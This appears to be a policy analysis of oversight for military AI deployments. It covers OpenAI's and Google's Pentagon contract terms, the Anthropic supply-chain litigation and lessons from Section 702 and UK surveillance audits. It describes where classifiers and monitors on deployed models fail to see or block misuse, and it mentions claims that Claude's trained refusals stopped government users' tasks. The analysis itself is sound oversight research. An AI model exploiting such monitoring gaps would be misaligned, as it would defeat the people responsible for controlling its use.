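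A breach would be hard for OpenAI to detect. Its classifiers might flag a request to rank targets, but an officer's review of the answer would happen outside the system. Even after an attack, a developer may not know whether its tools were used. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. OpenAI says it has more access than Anthropic did, but it would still need military records to establish whether a person had really made the decision.

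### Cloud-only deployment and control of the safeguards

OpenAI says it will run its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, so this rule makes such a use impossible. OpenAI is in a good position to enforce the rule because the Pentagon cannot install a model it does not have. OpenAI would probably discover a breach only if someone copied the model's weights or connected a weapon to the cloud service.

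The rule covers less than OpenAI suggests. According to Glover, an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the work of finding, tracking and analysing targets already happens in the cloud. A model there could do everything up to the final command. The source added that mass surveillance needs so much data that hardly anyone would run it outside the cloud, so the rule does nothing to prevent it.

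OpenAI also says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, that it will not supply a model with its "guardrails off", and that its classifiers will let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. This control over safeguards is the strongest of the terms because OpenAI interprets it and can immediately block a use it considers a breach, without first persuading the Pentagon.

Two things weaken this term. First, OpenAI has described it without quoting the contract, and has not published how often its classifiers raise alerts on classified networks, who reads the alerts, or what happened as a result. Second, OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards would also let it relax one at the Pentagon's request without telling anyone. An outside overseer would therefore need a record of changes to the safeguards as well as a usage log.

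### Cleared staff and termination

OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". This term does not prohibit any use, but it puts people who understand the model near those who use it. According to The Intercept, the amendment of 27 February lets OpenAI place its engineers in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

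An engineer there might well notice a misuse that a classifier missed. But the amendment describes the job as helping officials set up and use the system. Someone whose work depends on a unit's goodwill is badly placed to inspect that unit. The published terms do not give these staff a right to see logs, and anyone who found abuse could not lawfully describe classified details to colleagues who lack clearance.

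OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it, "as with any contract", but that it does not expect to need to. It mentions no smaller penalty, such as suspending one unit's access, and no duty to inform Congress or an inspector general. Termination would hurt OpenAI, which would lose the customer and its insight into how the military uses AI, while the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI had also just seen Hegseth move to bar Anthropic from government work as a supply-chain risk, a decision that a federal judge overturned in August.

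### Other suppliers on classified networks

OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, senior US official Jeremy Lewin said that xAI had accepted the same compromise as OpenAI and that Anthropic had rejected it. Google's contract, which followed in late April, seems looser. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI had kept discretion over its own.

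eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes more of the wording that The Information reported. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this aspirational language with no legal restrictions. His description seems fair. The phrase "should not" states an expectation, "appropriate" leaves the standard open, and Google has given up the means of insisting on its own reading. Since the oversight condition appears to apply to surveillance as well as weapons, the sentence might even permit mass surveillance if officials supervise it.

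On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight suppliers for its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and says they will provide their technology for "lawful operational use". It gives no other condition of use. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose". Several of the eight are best known for chips or cloud hosting, so responsibility for one deployment may be divided between the model's developer and the company that hosts it, and a limit in the developer's contract would not automatically bind the host.

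### A different direction for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed similar language in March 2026. Its clause would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA had planned to add the clause to its standing supply contracts but postponed it that month after requests from industry, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

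Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that a revised draft in June limited the licence to the purposes and work described in each contract, and to the model's commercially available features. According to Jenner & Block, the new draft would apply to all contracts that GSA administers whenever a language model processes government data, except for common products such as word processors. GSA took comments on the draft until 3 August.

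Suppliers pressed for the change largely to protect their intellectual property, but it would also give auditors a scope limit to check against. An agency would find it harder to demand a special model that refuses less, since its licence would cover only the commercial features. But the draft exempts contractors from disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets, so an auditor would need some other authority to examine the model itself.

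### What the redactions hide

The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. That section might establish who keeps a usage log, whether OpenAI's staff can read it and whom they must tell about a breach, or it might deal only with maintenance. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may include one.

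The government also withheld the descriptions of new work that it added to the 2025 agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Military secrecy is a good reason to hide what a model does in a particular operation. But a competitor would learn little about how the model works from a rule on what the Pentagon may do with it, so confidentiality is a poor reason to hide such a rule.

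Congress had not obtained the terms either. Warren wrote on 6 July that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the scope or substance of the eight contracts beyond the words "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of each, including any changes proposed during negotiations, and for an account of any differences between the contracts. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May, and whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance. She gave Hegseth until 20 July to reply, but a single senator cannot compel an answer.

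## What the Anthropic court cases put on record

In March 2026 Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the Pentagon, which had just barred it as a supplier. The suits concerned procurement and free speech, but Anthropic had to explain under oath what it can and cannot do once the military has its model. The Pentagon had good reason to contest that account because it had justified the bar partly by claiming that Anthropic could interfere with military operations.

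### What Anthropic can see and control

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the cases on 27 August 2026. She ruled by summary judgment, which a court may grant only when the parties have no genuine dispute over the facts that matter. Her order therefore shows which facts both sides accepted and which rest on evidence from Anthropic alone.

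Both sides accepted that Anthropic cannot read the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor, and that the monitor cannot block a request or change how the model behaves. They also accepted that the usage policy for the Pentagon is a contractual limit that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

The order does not identify who, if anyone, reads the risk scores. If Pentagon supervisors review them, the scores could serve as a crude internal warning. Otherwise the monitor only creates a record, which offers no protection until an inspector asks for it.

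The claims that Anthropic cannot view prompts or access, alter or shut down a deployed model rest on the company's own evidence, mainly a declaration by its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Lin called this evidence "unrebutted" and, elsewhere, "undisputed". The government never endorsed Ramasamy's account, but it offered nothing to rebut it and dropped its own contrary claim. On 17 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

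This is strong evidence, since the Pentagon ran the systems and would have gained by proving Anthropic wrong. But it covers only Claude on Pentagon systems, and OpenAI describes a different arrangement in which it runs its own classifiers.

The case also revealed that by January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the usage policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. When Anthropic announced its first exceptions in 2024, it kept the ban on "malicious cyber operations". Either the company later loosened that ban for the Pentagon, or it never considered lawful military hacking malicious. The only sign of this permission in its public policy is the general clause that allows exceptions.

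### The two limits and the deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans had been in the Pentagon's usage policy from the start.

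Anthropic gave different reasons for objecting to surveillance and to autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On autonomous warfare, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The objection to autonomous warfare could lapse as models improve, but the objection to surveillance was largely about the law.

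Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract wording with Michael from December until early March. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. But in January Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, which left Michael little room to compromise.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it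 to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he made formal determinations under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

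### The question about a military operation

Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. One of his reasons was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations, although he thought the existing contract clearly permitted that use. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software.

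The two courts described this episode differently. Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, law or morality, or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Both sides agreed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended". The D.C. Circuit therefore assumed that the executive's comment was about the contract, which Lin found the record did not establish.

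Whatever the executive meant by the question, a developer that cannot see prompts has few ways to learn about a particular use of its model except by asking someone who can. The Pentagon cited the question as a reason to distrust the company, which may make other suppliers hesitate to ask.

Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding a role in approving operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Michael said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If they did propose this, the Pentagon could fairly object, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer a call, but the proposal would have loosened a limit that already applied.

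### The California ruling

Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Lin held that Congress had covert acts in mind, not a company's open stance on contract terms. Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code. Two years later, the Pentagon wrote in its instructions that the threat came from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

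The government argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements and its question about the operation raised a risk that it would poison a future model. Lin saw no basis for that inference. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude on the kinds of tasks it plans to use the model for, and decides when to deploy it. At a hearing reported in NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers replied that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Tests may miss a hidden flaw, but this is true of every supplier's models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it trusted Anthropic.

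Hegseth had also skipped safeguards that Congress and his own department had created. He gave Congress no explanation of less intrusive measures. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government argued that these errors were harmless, but Lin disagreed. She also struck down the order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The government conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

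On the First Amendment, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, relying heavily on officials' own words. Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael, in his memorandum, had treated its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as part of the risk. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the clause in silence. Lin held that it had not proved this. The two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and granted the company a top secret facility clearance. Officials raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

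Lin also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the federal government to follow a fair process before it deprives anyone of liberty or property. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so without an emergency the government owed it notice and a chance to reply beforehand. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued. Lin thought earlier notice could have prevented a mistake, because the Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude remotely, and the company could easily have corrected that belief.

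She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude under § 4713 by two votes to one. Congress enacted that section in 2018 and defined supply-chain risk more broadly than it had in § 3252. The risk can come from "any person", not only an adversary. It includes sabotage and also the risk that a person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function.

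Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. He noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation then gave the Pentagon reason to doubt how Claude would perform.

Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and it could refuse a military user at a bad moment. But the refusals the government cited in the California case involved the CDC, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov.

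It is less clear whether a company "manipulates" its own product by openly designing it to refuse certain requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words describe different threats. The objection has force because developers commonly train their models to refuse something. A broad reading of "manipulate" could therefore cover almost any developer, and agencies would choose which ones to exclude based on how much they trusted them.

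The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), by law professor Eugene Volokh, quotes its reasoning at length. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract in July 2025 even though the company had argued for limits since its founding. Talks continued even after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term, so Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

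On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an agency decides, but the agency's head may delay notice for an urgent national security interest. The judges had already shown some deference on urgency in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the court's docket, quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

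Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment question. Clearinghouse reports instead that she thought Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk. That is probably an error, because it would undercut her reason for dissenting and fits poorly with her remarks at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company.

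### How both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed different government actions. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under § 4713, so Lin could not review that one. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the § 3252 designation, the president's order or Hegseth's ban on commercial ties. A company can also fall outside § 3252, which concerns adversaries, but within § 4713, which covers "any person".

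As a result, the Pentagon lost one designation but kept another that still excludes Claude. Section 4713 lets an agency bar a supplier from both its contracts and the subcontracts for its work. Civilian agencies are in a different position because Lin ruled against the orders several of them had used to carry out the president's ban.

The two courts disagree about why the government acted, partly because they applied different legal tests. Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken the same steps without Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. The courts also judged measures of different breadth. A refusal to accept a contract term might explain why the Pentagon stopped using a product, but it is a much weaker explanation for a ban covering agencies with no military role, or for an order that contractors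 stop all business with Anthropic.

Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal mattered, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy. But we cannot use it to fully separate the effects of the refusal and the speech, since Amodei refused in a public statement that criticised the Pentagon's position. Lin's evidence is more direct on motive, because the officials complained about Anthropic's public statements.

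### What the rulings mean for a supplier that wants limits

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may refuse to buy from a supplier that insists on the two limits. Neither decided whether the limits were wise, or whether the military may lawfully do what they forbade. Anthropic's claims did not require either court to examine what the Pentagon had done with Claude, so the cases do not establish whether the Pentagon kept to the limits while they were in force.

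A supplier can still propose scope limits and argue for them in public. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that refuses a term an agency considers essential risks more than losing that contract, because the agency may also be able to exclude it from other companies' work for the government. Section 4713 gives this power to agency heads in general, so a civilian department could try the same thing. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but the breadth of the phrases "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" supports its concern.

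Anthropic may lose more business than the designations legally require, because a cautious contractor may well decide that dropping Claude costs less than working out exactly where it may use it. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists the Justice Department's assurances in the California case that the § 3252 designation would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, or as a general tool for writing software. Those assurances did not cover § 4713. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

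The ruling also creates a problem for developers that build limits into the model, because the D.C. Circuit counted such limits as part of the risk. A trained refusal is more dependable than a contractual promise because it works even on a network the developer cannot see. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards on classified networks, and it could face the same argument if the Pentagon objected to one of them. For now, OpenAI has the Pentagon's agreement, which Anthropic lacked.

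A supplier could lower this risk by listing every trained restriction before delivery, letting the agency test them, and naming in the contract who will settle disputes over scope. That would address the court's concern that the Pentagon did not know how Claude would behave. It would not help with an agency that refuses any limit beyond those set by law.

Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary under § 3252 because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The ruling gives a developer some protection from that label, the harshest response to its questions, but does not entitle it to answers.

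### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier cases.

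The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, especially as full-court rehearings are rare, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling from another court give the judges more reason than usual to rehear this one.

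The government has also appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California. Both sides asked that court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August decision has since largely overtaken the injunction, but an appeal from that decision would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin and the D.C. Circuit's ruling survived, two federal appeals courts would disagree about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech or for refusing a contract term.

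## What inspections of signals intelligence have found

Neither court in the Anthropic cases had to examine what the Pentagon did with Claude. Judges and inspectors in the United States and Britain have spent years examining what intelligence agencies do with the communications they intercept, and some of their findings are public. Like the Pentagon's use of Claude, the agencies' work is secret, rests on broad legal powers and runs on systems that outsiders cannot access without permission.

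The best-documented American programme is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008. It lets the government make US phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners it believes to be abroad, without a court order for each person. Some of those foreigners communicate with Americans, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too. Analysts can later search the stored messages for a particular American, and the best-known abuses were such searches.

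### How Section 702 oversight works

The process starts at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose eleven judges also sit on ordinary federal courts. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask it to approve one or more certifications. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, explains that a certification describes a category of intelligence, such as terrorism or weapons proliferation. Each certification comes with written procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected data. The judges check these procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and review how well the agencies followed the previous year's procedures. Approval lasts up to a year.

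The court sometimes rejects certifications. In February 2025 it rejected a new one on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test that applies to information about Americans. The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved the new version in April.

ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, and the judges do not approve them individually. The NSA or the FBI must write a factual explanation for each phone number or email address it selects, and Justice Department lawyers review every NSA decision.

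Anyone searching for information about an American must intend to find foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find it, and avoid retrieving more than necessary. An FBI employee must also write down the reason and get approval from a supervisor or attorney before searching. The agencies keep a record of every search term that concerns an American, and the Justice Department must audit all of the FBI's searches about Americans within 180 days.

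The agencies and the department report every violation they identify to the court and to Congress. The court can order remedies, such as deleting data, and can narrow or end the government's authority to collect. Congress receives compliance assessments twice a year and a yearly report on the FBI's searches, and certain members and staff may attend the court's proceedings. Congress has always given the law an expiry date, so the agencies periodically have to ask for its renewal.

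### The law in December 2026

The law was automatically repealed when its latest expiry date passed on 12 June 2026 without a renewal, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire, companies must still obey them, and the court keeps its oversight powers. According to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), the court reportedly gave its latest one-year approval in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

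After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. ODNI counted only 606 targets under such orders in 2025, so most Section 702 surveillance would probably have to stop or move to another legal basis.

The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose doing so without major reforms, and have long sought to require officials to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

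An expiry date gives legislators leverage. The 180-day audits and several other controls became law in 2024 because the agencies needed Congress to renew their powers. But the law's lapse has had little effect on the agencies so far, because the old orders remain in force for nine months after it. Anyone who puts a time limit on an AI exemption would have to decide whether work already under way must stop when the exemption expires.

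### The FBI's count of searches about Americans

The FBI conducts both criminal and intelligence investigations, so its searches are the most sensitive. It can search only the data it receives, which came from about 3% of targets in 2025. The figures below come from two editions of ODNI's report.

| Twelve months to the end of November | Unique search terms about Americans | All searches, including repeats |
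|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | 1,324,057 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 3,394,053 |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 204,090 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | not given |
| 2024 | 5,518 | not given |
| 2025 | 7,413 | not given |

The FBI first published a count of all searches, because its systems could not identify repeats. It then switched to counting unique terms, so that an email address counts once however many people search for it. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for 2022 gives both counts for three years. The 3.4 million searches of 2021 are therefore not directly comparable with the 7,413 unique terms of 2025. Counted by unique terms, the number still fell by more than 99% between those years, from just under three million to 7,413.

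Even the consistent measure counts search terms rather than people, so one American may account for ten terms, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses. "Americans" here also covers permanent residents and some companies and associations. When FBI staff run many searches together as a "batch job", the system labels every term as American if the batch includes even one American, so a batch with one American and 49 foreigners adds 50 to the total.

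Batches also explain much of the 2021 peak. Early that year the FBI ran about 1.9 million searches in one investigation of foreign hackers who were trying to break into critical US infrastructure, and many of the search terms concerned possible victims. Without those searches the total would have been roughly 1.5 million, not far above the year before. The peak is therefore poor evidence that agents suddenly became more interested in Americans. It may be more revealing that the FBI normally ran well over a million searches a year.

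The number of search terms rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in 2025, an increase of about a third, although ODNI says it "increased slightly". The FBI did not explain the rise in its letter to Congress, and a spokesperson declined to comment, The Record reported. According to ODNI's report, the FBI used at least 786 of the terms mainly to protect the person it was searching for, and at least 3,934 concerned someone it was already investigating. This breakdown is more useful to an overseer than the total, because a search to warn a hacking victim raises different questions from a search for a suspect.

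### The improper searches

These totals do not show how many searches broke the rules. The public learned that only on 19 May 2023, when a court unsealed its opinion of April 2022. *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (McBrien, 2023) reports that, according to the opinion, the FBI had used the database improperly about 278,000 times. The FBI had searched for crime victims, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd. It also ran a batch search on 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress.

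The 278,000 figure is a count of improper searches, not of people or decisions to break the rules, so one employee who searches a list of donors can add thousands to it. The examples also span at least two of the years in the table, so dividing the figure by a single year's total would not give an error rate.

In October 2021 the court postponed its yearly decision so that the government could supply more information about the FBI's violations, and it later extended the review again, according to *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*. Judge Rudolph Contreras then approved the programme for another year because of changes the FBI had made. He called the violations "persistent and widespread", as quoted in National Review.

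The delay gave the judge more information but put little pressure on the agencies, because the previous year's approval stayed in force throughout. The court can narrow or end the programme, but doing so is hard when the government says the programme protects lives. Most of the court's influence seems to have come from softer powers, such as demanding reports and requiring fixes.

The public learned about the violations more than a year after the judge described them. In 2024 Congress set a 180-day deadline for reviewing whether the government can declassify the court's opinions, but only those that include a significant interpretation of law. The order of March 2026 was still unpublished in early December, although the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked in April for its release. Outsiders cannot check whether the deadline applies to the order without seeing it.

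### What brought the numbers down

Until the summer of 2021, an FBI search across several databases included Section 702 data by default, and some staff did not realise they were searching it. The FBI then changed its software so that staff had to opt in. It also began to require an attorney's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. ODNI reports that the monthly average number of searches fell substantially after these two changes. New guidance and compulsory yearly training followed that winter.

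The 2024 law made many of these controls permanent and added to them. It required approval before every search about an American, banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime, and required minimum penalties for staff who break the rules and for supervisors who let them. The FBI had already adopted a procedure for dealing with violations in 2023. According to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, anyone involved in a violation now immediately loses access to the raw data while officials review the case.

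According to the fact sheet, the FBI's compliance rate is 98.9%, and the Justice Department and the FBI's internal auditors review all searches about Americans. If that rate applied to all 7,413 terms in 2025, about 80 would have broken the rules, which is a great improvement. But the rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as being about Americans, so a search that it mislabelled or never logged could not lower the rate.

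An independent review broadly supports the official account. The 2024 law ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review the FBI's searches, which led to DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). The reviewers found fewer violations, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). However, they had looked at only one year and would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past" (quoted in CQ-Roll Call, 2025).

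The inspector general was also uneasy about who approves searches. The law allows a supervisor to approve them, but the FBI chose to let only attorneys do so, and compliance improved afterwards. The FBI had considered letting some supervisors approve searches too, and told the inspector general that it would not do so for now but might in future. The FBI can therefore change the attorney-only rule on its own, even though the rule is one of the controls behind the good figures.

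A less successful control is the requirement, in force since 2018, that the FBI obtain a court order before it reads the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal investigations. In the two years to November 2022 the FBI obtained none. Reviewers found six cases in which it should have obtained one. In each, the employee had not realised that the rule applied, because the investigation belonged to another field office. The FBI did not use the results to pursue the people under investigation, but the requirement had no effect in these cases, and only the later audit revealed the failures.

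### Britain's approval by minister and judge

Britain involves judges more directly in individual decisions. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a warrant to intercept communications, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must normally approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases, the commissioner decides within three working days after the warrant is issued. This "double lock", as officials call it, covers warrants for named people and bulk warrants, which let an agency collect foreign communications in large quantities and examine them later for listed purposes. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, assessing whether the minister's decision was lawful and proportionate, not whether the commissioner would have made the same one.

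The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads these judges, also runs a body of inspectors who visit the agencies, read warrant applications and examine records of how staff used the material. The law requires officials to give the inspectors the documents and help they need. Agencies must report their own errors, and the Commissioner's annual report must give how many errors there were, how many were serious and how many affected people the Commissioner told.

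This British count covers only errors, whereas the FBI's yearly total measures activity, most of it lawful. A rise in the British number might mean that staff are breaking more rules, or that they have become better at reporting their mistakes. An error qualifies as "serious" only if it caused someone significant prejudice or harm. A breach of that person's human rights is not enough by itself, so many people will never learn that an agency mishandled their data.

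Neither judges nor inspectors prevented the worst known failure. MI5, the domestic security service, kept intercepted material on computer systems where it could not be sure who had copied the material or whether anyone had deleted it on time. MI5 told the Commissioner in early 2019, years after people inside the service had learned of serious problems. The case became public that year, partly through a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019. It also found that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries. The tribunal declared the conduct unlawful but did not quash the warrants.

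The double lock failed here because ministers and judges approved warrants on the understanding that MI5 stored and deleted material properly, and MI5 had not told them otherwise. A second approval adds little when both approvers rely on the same incomplete application. Inspectors are in a better position, but they had been reading warrant paperwork, and the fault was in the storage systems. For AI, this suggests that an overseer should examine the machines that hold prompts, outputs and copied files, as well as the forms that authorise their use.

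### What the European Court of Human Rights required

In May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's older bulk interception law in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*. It accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, but held that the British system had violated the rights to privacy and freedom of expression.

The judges found three main faults in the law. A minister had authorised the interception without independent approval. Warrant applications had not described the categories of "selectors", the terms analysts use to pick out messages from the intercepted traffic. Analysts could also use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. Britain had already replaced much of that law by the time of the ruling, and the double lock deals with the first fault.

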